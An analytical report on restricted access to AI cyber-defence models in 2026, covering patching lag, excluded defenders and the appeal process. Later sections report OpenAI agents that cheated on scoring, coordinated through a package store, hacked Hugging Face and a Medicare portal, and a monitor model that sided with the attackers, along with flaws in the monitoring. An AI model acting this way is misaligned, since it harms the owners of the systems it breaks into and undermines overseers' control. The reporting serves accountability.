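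An attacker also needs somewhere to run the model. The best open model that fits on one server scores about 10 points below the best open model overall on a general index, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so an attacker with modest equipment is further behind than the usual estimates suggest. But attackers can close that gap by renting more machines, and small models are improving. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws, one of them in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

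A reasonable estimate of the lag in hacking ability during 2026 is four to seven months. Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, so GLM-5.3 doesn't disprove it. But one capable model that anyone can download is enough to end the head start.

Few defenders got all of that time. Glasswing's first partners had a little over four months between the April launch and GLM-5.3's release, and some had started a few weeks earlier. The 150 organisations that joined in June had less than three months. Defenders who gained access after Anthropic opened its tiers to applications in October had no head start over GLM-5.3, although they have one over whatever open model eventually matches Mythos 5.2.

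### Ten thousand invented flaws

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose early users find 10,000 serious flaws on the first day, programmers patch 800 a month, and attackers get an equally good model after nine months. By then programmers have patched 7,200 flaws, leaving 2,800 unpatched.

This assumes that everyone installs each patch the day it comes out. If installation takes three months instead, the 2,400 patches from the last three months of the head start aren't protecting anybody when the attackers arrive. The number of flaws the attackers can use rises from 2,800 to 5,200. The last three rows of the table each change one further assumption.

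| Assumption | No patch yet | Patched but not installed | Open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months, immediate installation | 2,800 | 0 | 2,800 |
| Nine months, installation takes three months | 2,800 | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| Head start of five months, not nine | 6,000 | 2,400 | 8,400 |
| 1,600 patches a month, not 800 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Installation takes one month, not three | 2,800 | 800 | 3,600 |

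In this example, doubling the rate of patching helps more than the extra four months of secrecy. That may not hold with a longer head start, which could give even slow programmers time to finish, but the real figures look more like the rows with slow patching. If all 9,300 patches reported in October fixed serious flaws, programmers were releasing about 1,550 a month. At that pace they would need about 21 months to patch the 33,000 serious flaws already on the list, and the search for more continues.

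The example treats all flaws as equal and assumes that attackers will find every one, which overstates the danger. It also leaves out how much harm a single flaw can do. Patching 7,200 other flaws doesn't protect the clinics' patients if the flaw in the booking software is among the 2,800 left unpatched.

### Patches that nobody has installed

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but turning that flaw into a working exploit used to take skill and time. For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for 8 of them on its own. It did the same for 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches, without the source code.

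Attackers can now use a downloaded model to develop some exploits from published fixes. Firefox's programmers work in public, so a fix can appear in the source code before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that researchers there used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim.

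Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update (Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*). This helps less against an attacker whose model can work out the flaw from the changed code. The 2,400 patches in the example that have not been installed are therefore probably a worse problem than the 2,800 flaws with no patch, because a patch can show attackers where to find the flaw it fixes.

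Some patches also have to pass through other companies before they reach users. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake of a bank's website. Help Net Security reported that the library had a patch by late May. But a company that built wolfSSL into a router or a car has to put the new version into its own product and get it to the owners, and some owners will never install it.

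News of a flaw sometimes leaks before a fix is available. On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after auditing the code with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. Word had leaked before the release, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

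A rumour like that helps someone with a capable model, who can use it to search PHP rather than all software. It helps a website owner much less, because the owner can't write the patch and may have to choose between staying exposed and shutting visitors out. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. The defenders had used AI and reported the flaws privately, but they still lost control of the timing.

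### Does restriction slow defenders more than attackers?

Critics of restricted access argue that it makes most defenders start late, when they should start as early as possible. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it immediately, while a defender has to find many and then wait for other people to patch the software and install the updates.

Some evidence suggests that early access does get software fixed in time. When OpenAI's escaped models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face defended itself with the help of GLM-5.2, which it could run without anyone's approval. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on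 capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Papadatos's argument is stronger than Delangue's when a capability is new, because the hospital has years of old flaws to fix and the gang has none.

More than a fifth of the findings on Anthropic's ledger, about 1,650 of 7,349, are duplicates. Garrity had warned that the longer findings sat unreported, the more likely someone else was to find and fix them first. If that explains most of the duplicates, other people were finding many of the same flaws, and attackers may have been too. But some duplicates could be Anthropic's model finding the same flaw twice, and nearly all the duplicates appeared on the ledger between September and November, after GLM-5.3 came out.

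The critics' argument is weakest for famous open-source projects. Stenberg doesn't need more people sending him reports about curl. If maintainers already have more reports than they can handle, giving everyone a better model for finding flaws adds to the backlog and may make the important reports harder to spot. They need help checking reports and writing patches. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches and to catch flaws before a product ships.

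The argument is much stronger for the booking-software company. Nobody has ever looked for flaws in its code, so it has no queue of reports. Restricting access therefore delays the first step, finding flaws, without speeding up any of the others.

So the effect of restriction probably differs between kinds of software, and a single count of flaws can't measure it. The most useful data would be the date each flaw passed each step and the share of users who had installed the patch after a week, a month and three months. Installation figures would be easy to get for software that updates itself, and researchers could estimate the rest by scanning the internet for old versions.

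Researchers could also test directly whether the head start was long enough. They could have GLM-5.3 search the versions of partners' software that were in use in April, then count how many of the flaws it found had widely installed patches by August. Early access kept those flaws from attackers using that model. Running the same search on similar software from companies outside Glasswing would show how many flaws those companies fixed without early access. The difference between the two groups would be a fair measure of how much the restriction helped, as long as the researchers accounted for Glasswing's partners already having more money and larger security teams.

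## Who is left out, and what exclusion costs them

Waiting for access harms the booking-software company much more than it harms a famous project like curl. Leaving someone out can still be fair if the reason relates to the risk they pose or to how much the model would help them. Some of the reasons for exclusion in 2026 met that standard, but others had more to do with diplomacy or were never published.

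### Findings without the model

People who never use a model can still benefit from what it finds if somebody tells them. But at first, Project Glasswing's terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reports that the partners had asked for this because they feared exposing unfixed flaws and becoming targets if attackers learned they were taking part.

In May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they allowed the usual time for a patch. Critics had argued that the secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Representative Gottheimer made a similar case in a letter and urged OpenAI and other rivals to allow sharing too. But the letter seems to have arrived a few days after Anthropic started notifying partners, so it probably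 added to the pressure without causing the change.

American banks in the programme have been passing findings to community and regional banks outside it. Anthropic also agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks on weaknesses in the financial system, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked for the briefing. He chairs a board of financial regulators from the G20 countries, including South Africa, Brazil, Mexico and Argentina.

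The new terms allow partners to share the flaws they find but don't require it, and partners can share only what they looked for. A community bank might hear about a flaw in a payment program that JPMorgan also uses, but it won't hear about flaws in the program its own contractor wrote.

### Small services and competitors

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members largely by how many people an attack on them could hurt. That is relevant, but it doesn't account for how much the model would help each organization. A large software vendor already employs people to find flaws. Water systems, electricity providers and local governments have long lacked the money, staff and time to do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

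A small utility could in principle have applied to OpenAI's programme from February. But OpenAI's large subsidy for such organisations did not come until 3 September, after GLM-5.3's release had ended the head start.

Competitors of the admitted firms had a different complaint. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named publicly, although Bank of America had also taken part from the beginning, according to Retail Banker International. By late April, several more American banks had access and the rest of the industry was trying to catch up, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. A vice chair of the Federal Reserve said that banks of all sizes had raised concerns about access (quoted in GARP, 2026). A very large bank has a good claim to early access because so many other firms depend on it, but Anthropic published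 nothing to explain why one large bank got the model weeks before another.

Security vendors gain a more direct advantage, because they can sell what the model does. On 22 June, OpenAI let vetted vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into products for their own customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic invited vendors on 21 August to register for a similar arrangement with Mythos 5. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had received Mythos Preview 19 weeks earlier.

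### Researchers and maintainers

Anthropic's October rules still keep researchers who work alone out of exploit development. An employer can control its staff's devices and network, so preferring organisations lowers the risk that a thief steals an approved account, but it doesn't make the person using the account more honest. Excluded researchers lose bounties, and everyone else loses the chance to fix flaws like the one the hobbyist Justicz found in software used by Ubuntu.

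Open-source maintainers could ask for access to Glasswing from the start, and Anthropic gave priority to critical software. That priority makes Linux a good place to start. But a volunteer whose small library is used unnoticed in thousands of products may not know that the library is critical, and Anthropic may not know either.

### How European bodies got access

Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring. According to The Next Web, they had learned that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and public services use daily, and no European institution could see those findings. Anthropic turned EU regulators down. IAPP reported that it also declined an invitation to discuss the model with members of the European Parliament, citing short notice, while OpenAI offered the EU its own latest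 model. Thirty members of the Parliament then wrote to the European Commission, calling for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to Mythos.

On 29 May, Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco and invited it to arrange access for ENISA. A few days later the Financial Times reported that ENISA and NATO were joining Glasswing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

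But ENISA couldn't use the model yet. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up its own security safeguards. The two sides then negotiated for months over what the access would cover, and the US export-control order of 12 June delayed it further. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, without the newer version 5.1. ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after that model's release.

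The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models on 2 August, and had said it would use that power to get Mythos if necessary. It hasn't said whether the pressure produced the agreement, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

Asking ENISA for safeguards was reasonable, because its account would be a target for thieves. The order in which countries got access is harder to justify on security grounds. Three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos in May after the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Japan's prime minister, while EU regulators were still waiting (Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*). FStech's *Japan megabanks secure access to Anthropic’s restricted AI cybersecurity model* cites a Nikkei report that Bessent and the prime minister had probably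 discussed Mythos. It isn't obvious that a bank in Tokyo would keep the model more secure than a bank in Frankfurt, or that it needs the model more.

### Asia, Africa and Latin America

The Financial Times named 14 countries with organisations in the June expansion, and Business Today (2026) repeats the list. India is the only one that isn't rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. The list is incomplete because Anthropic mentioned more than 15 countries without naming them.

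ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports that no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was among the first partners in April. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, compared the threat to war and told Indian banks to secure their systems. The government also opened talks with Washington and Anthropic. By early June, fewer than ten Indian organisations had access, from telecoms, finance and cybersecurity, and none was a big Indian IT services company (MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026)). Those companies maintain software for clients around the world, so they look like strong candidates for access under Anthropic's own test.

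India's exclusion was partly its own choice. Indian officials argued that banks and telecoms companies can't rely on AI that runs on foreign computers, and wanted Anthropic's models hosted in India, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. India has also barred its banks from using Mythos over security fears, Regulation Asia reports. Banks that comply will find their security flaws later, but they won't send details of them to a foreign company.

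Elsewhere, news of Mythos arrived well before any access to it. South African banks went on high alert in April, according to TechCentral's *Mythos forces South African banks onto high alert*. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) argued in April that a restricted release decides who gets time to prepare and who must manage the consequences afterwards. In August, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team told local defenders about Anthropic's general verification programme and its fund for open-source software. Both are open to outsiders, but applying in August gave Thai defenders no head start over GLM-5.3.

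The risk that a government could compel access is a reason to examine applicants from some countries more closely. But that risk doesn't explain why nobody in Kenya or Chile is on the list. Anthropic could have offered to scan an electricity grid's software there without giving anyone an account.

### What the June shutdown changed abroad

The Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. British hospitals, companies and researchers lost Fable 5 without warning, according to Al Carns, a British member of parliament quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). The immediate damage was probably small, since Fable 5 was three days old. *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (IO+, 2026) expresses doubt that any European company had yet built its business on the model.

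Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. The US government reportedly wasn't going to grant Britain one, and discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with the EU without committing to anything (TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*). Only approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back, so the longer-lasting harm to foreigners was losing the stronger model and knowing that it could happen again.

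European politicians responded to the shutdown by calling for European models, though many of the plans were older than the shutdown. The Commission had published its technology package on 3 June, and the French developer Mistral was already working in May on a cybersecurity product for banks without access to Mythos, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Plans Cybersecurity Tool for Banks Cut off From Mythos* (2026). The Commission aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to secure €422 billion of investment over ten years, though it hasn't settled where the money will come from. Even if all of that happens, it will come far too late to help with the flaws that today's models can find.

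Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, suggests building smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the American ones. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants Europe to pool computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says complete independence is unachievable and predicts that Europe will use its own systems for national security data and American ones for most business. The Commission and ENISA are preparing a blueprint for access to advanced models, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. If the platform works, developers will no longer be able to object that Europe lacks a safe place to put their models.

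Other regions have their own AI projects, including Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. In her RUSI article, Hurel expects American restrictions to encourage such projects. These projects mainly serve local languages, so a security team in Santiago that needs to find flaws this year will more likely download a Chinese model than use one of these.

### Credits, free scans and hidden models

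The biggest remedy is OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy, which gives priority to water and electricity companies, among others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's products, and that the company wants recipients to use the credit within six months. The subsidy started in the United States, with partner countries to follow.

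Credits pay for finding flaws and drafting fixes, but a utility still needs somebody who understands its pumps to install the fixes. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a pilot that partly meets this need by combining access with training and hands-on help for public bodies and water systems. OpenAI runs it with an organisation that already shares threat information among them. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI had also offered states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical help. OpenAI says their teams found and fixed problems without interrupting the water supply. The pilot looks more valuable per dollar than the credits, because it supplies the skills that small utilities lack.

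Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund also pays in credits. It supports organisations that help maintainers patch widely used software, automate that work or try designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants, so a volunteer with one small library depends on a grant-holder noticing it.

When an AI company scans software for free, nobody has to vet the maintainers who receive the patches. OpenAI now spends some of its own computing on finding and fixing flaws in open-source code. Its work on the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 potential flaws, which few volunteers could pay. The Vanguard USA cites two accounts of the result. CyberScoop reported that the owners had patched everything, while TechCrunch mentioned only that OpenAI had prepared patches. OpenAI chooses the projects, and it can't scan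 the clinics' booking software unless the company hands over its code.

A fourth approach is to give customers the model's findings without direct access to the model. In Claude Security, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access, and it would suit the booking company well. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws is useful to a thief. Anthropic offers the scans for code the customer owns, but someone with a copy of the booking software might claim to own it. At launch, the Mythos scans were also available only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans, who pay for usage, which excluded small organisations for a reason unrelated to risk or need.

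### When an award doesn't lead to use

Even free access may go unused while an institution decides whether to let its staff use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines this delay in programmes that give academics access to advanced AI or the computing to run it. None of the programmes was specifically for cybersecurity, but a university security lab could face the same delay.

Lavinda examined the public terms of ten programmes. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access lasted, and seven didn't report whether anyone used it. In eight or nine, the terms didn't establish that a researcher who received an award could begin the intended work without further approval from their institution. That count includes unclear cases as well as confirmed ones, and the two separate AI-assisted readings she had done of each document often disagreed on this point. She had expected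 to find many hidden requirements for applicants but found only three.

Lavinda also followed her own award, which gave her 25 places for a research team at an American university. The university's policy required a review of AI tools, even free ones. She asked whether supervised students could use the places with public data, and what approval they needed. The university's system created a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had given her a substantive answer.

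One unanswered ticket shows how OpenAI could count an organisation as a member of Daybreak while its staff still don't dare to log in, though it can't show how common this is. Lavinda proposes that programmes publish the share of awards that recipients use and how long they take to start. Those figures matter especially for a subsidy with a six-month target, because a utility whose lawyers take four months has only two left.

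### A national bank and a rural water utility

Suppose a developer can give access to only one more organisation this month, and both a national bank and a rural water utility apply. It could choose the one where access would prevent more harm, draw lots if both qualify, or sell the place to whoever pays more.

A rule of preventing the most harm could favour the utility, even though an attack on the bank would cost far more. What matters is how much the model changes the chance of an attack. The bank already has hundreds of security staff and other good tools, while nobody has ever checked the utility's systems. The figures here are invented.

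| Applicant | Cost of a serious attack | Drop in the yearly chance of one | Average harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | $500 million | 0.1 percentage points | $500,000 |
| Utility that can make repairs | $20 million | 5 percentage points | $1 million |
| Utility that can't | $20 million | 1 percentage point | $200,000 |

The utility should go first if it has someone to make the repairs; otherwise the bank should. Anthropic's 100-million-person test covers only something like the second column. The rule's weakness is that nobody knows the values in the third column precisely, and applicants have a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

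Drawing lots avoids those guesses and gives the utility the same chance as any other applicant. With many applicants, most places would go to small organisations, because there are more of them. But if every applicant needs hardware login keys and a dedicated security team, the utility can't enter the draw. A lottery also ignores real differences between applicants, so it would sometimes pass over a bank that has just discovered an attack in progress.

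If the place goes to whoever pays more, the bank wins easily. A high price discourages people from using computing they don't need, but what applicants will pay depends mostly on how much money they have. A full subsidy like OpenAI's removes the bank's advantage, so the developer needs one of the other rules to choose between the applicants.

A developer can often admit both applicants, because a second account takes only some computing power and a few hours of a reviewer's time. People who can teach a utility to use the model and fix the flaws it finds are much scarcer. They should go first to the utilities where they would clearly prevent the most harm. If 400 similar utilities then apply for the last 20 places, drawing lots is fairer than pretending to rank them.

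## Who answers for misuse, wrong refusals and the companies' own use?

Some of a company's decisions about access will turn out badly, however it fills its last places. An approved member may use the model to steal, or the company may refuse someone it should have approved. The company or a government with early access may also do harm with the model. In each case, someone should have to give an explanation to people who can question it and impose consequences. The companies have written far more rules for their members than for themselves.

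### When an approved user does harm

Suppose the six-person testing firm gets Red Team Access, and a tester uses it to write the script that copies letters from the clinics' booking system. He will answer for it only if someone has a record of what he did, notices it, cuts off his access, tells the clinics and takes him to court.

The record may not exist, because Anthropic exempts some organisations from its data-retention rule. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, Anthropic accepts only exempt organisations for now, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged activity. If a dishonest employee at one of them misused the model, Anthropic might have very few records to review. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers whose data it doesn't keep to set up a separate system called Private Safety Processing.

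Noticing the theft is even harder. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra looks for signs that the model is going beyond the user's instructions, such as opening sensitive information without permission, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). That could catch a model that strays, but the tester's model is doing what he told it to. International Business Times reports that for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, which helps only if OpenAI knows what the clinics actually authorised.

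Either company can easily cut off access by closing an account as soon as it sees a violation, but that doesn't get the letters back.

It is much less clear who tells the clinics. Neither company's main programme page explains when the company would warn a victim or call the police. California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". But the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*), so stolen referral letters probably wouldn't count.

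The tester has no good defence in court, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. His firm might also have to compensate the clinics. OpenAI makes members responsible for staying within their approved scope, and its Cyber Abuse Policy forbids them to exceed their permission.

The AI developer's legal liability is untested. A patient would probably have to persuade a court that the developer approved the firm carelessly and that the approval led to the theft. The developer could reply that the tester might have used a downloaded model instead. It could also point to its warnings, since OpenAI tells organisations on the application form that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

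The province of British Columbia is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the use of the company's technology in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The case could show how far a court will hold a developer responsible for what a user does, though it does not concern trusted access.

### When a company refuses the wrong person

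Applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence. They keep any lower tier they received during the review and can download a copy of their application, which would be useful in a dispute. But Anthropic promises only to email a decision or a request for more information, not to explain a refusal.

Approved members can lose access too. Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This condition protects members a little, because Anthropic has to believe there was a violation, but nobody else gets to check whether there was one.

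OpenAI's terms are stricter in some ways. A person who fails the identity check can try again only if the website offers another attempt. If the account remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Members who lose access because of their plan or security settings do learn which requirement they no longer meet, but fixing the problem doesn't restore their access automatically, and OpenAI may refuse them when they reapply.

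A forger who learned which identity check had caught him could correct the forgery, so there is good reason to keep the checks secret. But secrecy also makes ordinary mistakes hard to fix. A security researcher describes one possible mistake in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. Anthropic had accepted the researcher instantly, but OpenAI kept refusing, even though its outside identity service had reported success. A teammate got in after trying several devices, which suggests a software fault. OpenAI's support staff replied that the programme didn't support "retries or appeals". The company now allows some retries.

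Another member lost Daybreak Blue after having it for more than a month, according to a second thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. Support blamed a technical issue and told the member to reapply. OpenAI then refused the new application, and Support couldn't restore the earlier approval.

Both accounts are one-sided, and OpenAI may have had reasons for the refusals that it couldn't disclose. But OpenAI confirms on its help page that some Blue members lost access because of a verification problem, and apologises for the error. It also warns them that reapplying doesn't guarantee they will get access back, so they could lose it permanently because of OpenAI's mistake.

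Neither company mentions an independent appeal in its programme rules. For the second member, an appeal could have been very simple. A reviewer would only have had to check whether OpenAI had approved the account before the fault and whether it had any new reason to reject it, without judging how dangerous the person was.

### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

Access programmes control what customers do, but the developer's own staff and automated agents don't have to apply for access. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), an expert brief from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 support that argument.

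In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym with its usual filters turned off to measure everything the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, with no direct internet access, and could reach only an internal store of software packages.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that agents had already gained administrator control of that store on 26 June, and that their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI's security staff investigated, paused some tests, dealt with the flaw the agents had used and switched to a clean copy of the store. The company approved a restart on 7 July.

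It then launched tens of thousands of agents. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave each other messages in the package store. About 1,200 agents joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Soon about 700 agents were attacking the company, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work, even though they knew this was out of scope.

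Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, as Willison notes. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. A week later, it added that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

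OpenAI disclosed a lot within six weeks, but its decision to restart the tests is harder to defend. It already knew that agents had taken over an internal system when it gave many thousands more agents access to a fresh copy of the same software.

Outside testers had similar problems. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two organisations evaluating its models had found activity that went beyond the limits of their tests. Any duty to report such incidents should therefore cover evaluators as well as developers.

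### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was much slower to disclose an earlier break-in, in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament:

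- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff see the email during their daily check of the inbox.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability.
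- **19 September:** The prime minister's office has heard about it by now, nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public on 24 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. It attributed the delay between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese said Altman had conceded that the company's protocols had fallen short.

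The damage was small, but the portal still had a flaw that one AI agent had already exploited, and Services Australia could have started fixing it in August. Data-breach laws usually place the duty to report on whoever holds the data, but in this case only the intruder knew about the breach. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, which puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" to publication, Tom's Hardware reports. Publishing slowly can protect a victim who hasn't fixed the flaw, but it doesn't justify waiting four weeks to tell the victim.

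An Australian taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law suits AI agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Computer-crime laws usually require a person who knew the access was unauthorised, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in. A human researcher who deliberately did the same could face prosecution. If nobody is responsible when an agent does it, companies have less reason to supervise their agents. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

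Misuse by a government could be even harder to uncover. If the NSA used its 30-day preview to collect flaws for spying, a developer that hosted the model might see signs of this in its logs. But to report them, it would have to complain about the agency whose director decides whether its next model is covered. The NSA's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees could investigate, probably in secret.

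### What the GPT-6 Cyber figure covers

OpenAI has since trained a model that stays within its limits much more reliably. International Business Times reports that GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its limits in 0.07% of the test runs OpenAI graded, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. At those rates, the new model would exceed its limits in about 21 of 30,000 runs, and the old one in about 1,650.

OpenAI ran the test without the safety instructions it adds when customers use the model, so customers may see even fewer violations. But the figure measures only how often the model itself exceeds the limits it was given, not how well OpenAI can spot a thief who lies about what he is allowed to attack. It also doesn't show whether a violation was a harmless extra search or a break-in.

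It could also understate the risk when many agents work at once. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the shared message board as the Hugging Face attack grew, and that more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. If one agent in a thousand misbehaves and then recruits others, the rate for agents working alone is a poor guide to what the group will do. OpenAI could test for this by putting a few misbehaving agents among many GPT-6 Cyber agents and counting how many follow them.

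### Keeping the strongest models inside

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

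Keeping a model inside the company protects people from customers who would misuse it, but much less from the developer's own agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were running that prototype.

Internal-only use also makes it harder for outsiders to find problems. *Model access for third-parties*, an online essay from the summer, argues that independent safety researchers need models as good as the ones developers use internally. Its author expected public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and thought the most serious cause of the gap was developers not releasing models at all. The essay is mainly about using the models for research, but commenters argue that outsiders also need deeper access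 to study how the models behave.

Defenders would lose as well. The booking company can't repair its software with a model that only Anthropic's staff may use, although Anthropic could still scan the code on the company's behalf. If a rival releases an equally strong model, attackers will have one before most defenders do. The case for keeping a model in-house is therefore strongest when the developer can contain it, outsiders can inspect it, and important defenders still get its findings.

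### What outside inspectors can see

Outside testing before a release has had limits. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its published account.

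After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay for their work. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and they published a damaging account of what the agents had done. But their review was limited to seven questions. It didn't cover the company's own investigation, its planned fixes or the agents' later takeover of some of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers couldn't query the prototype that led the attack.

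There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it made errors and often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and couldn't rule out that it had lied. Even so, the researchers thought the arrangement set an excellent precedent.

From 21 July to 11 August, a separate review examined how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. One researcher from each organisation found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

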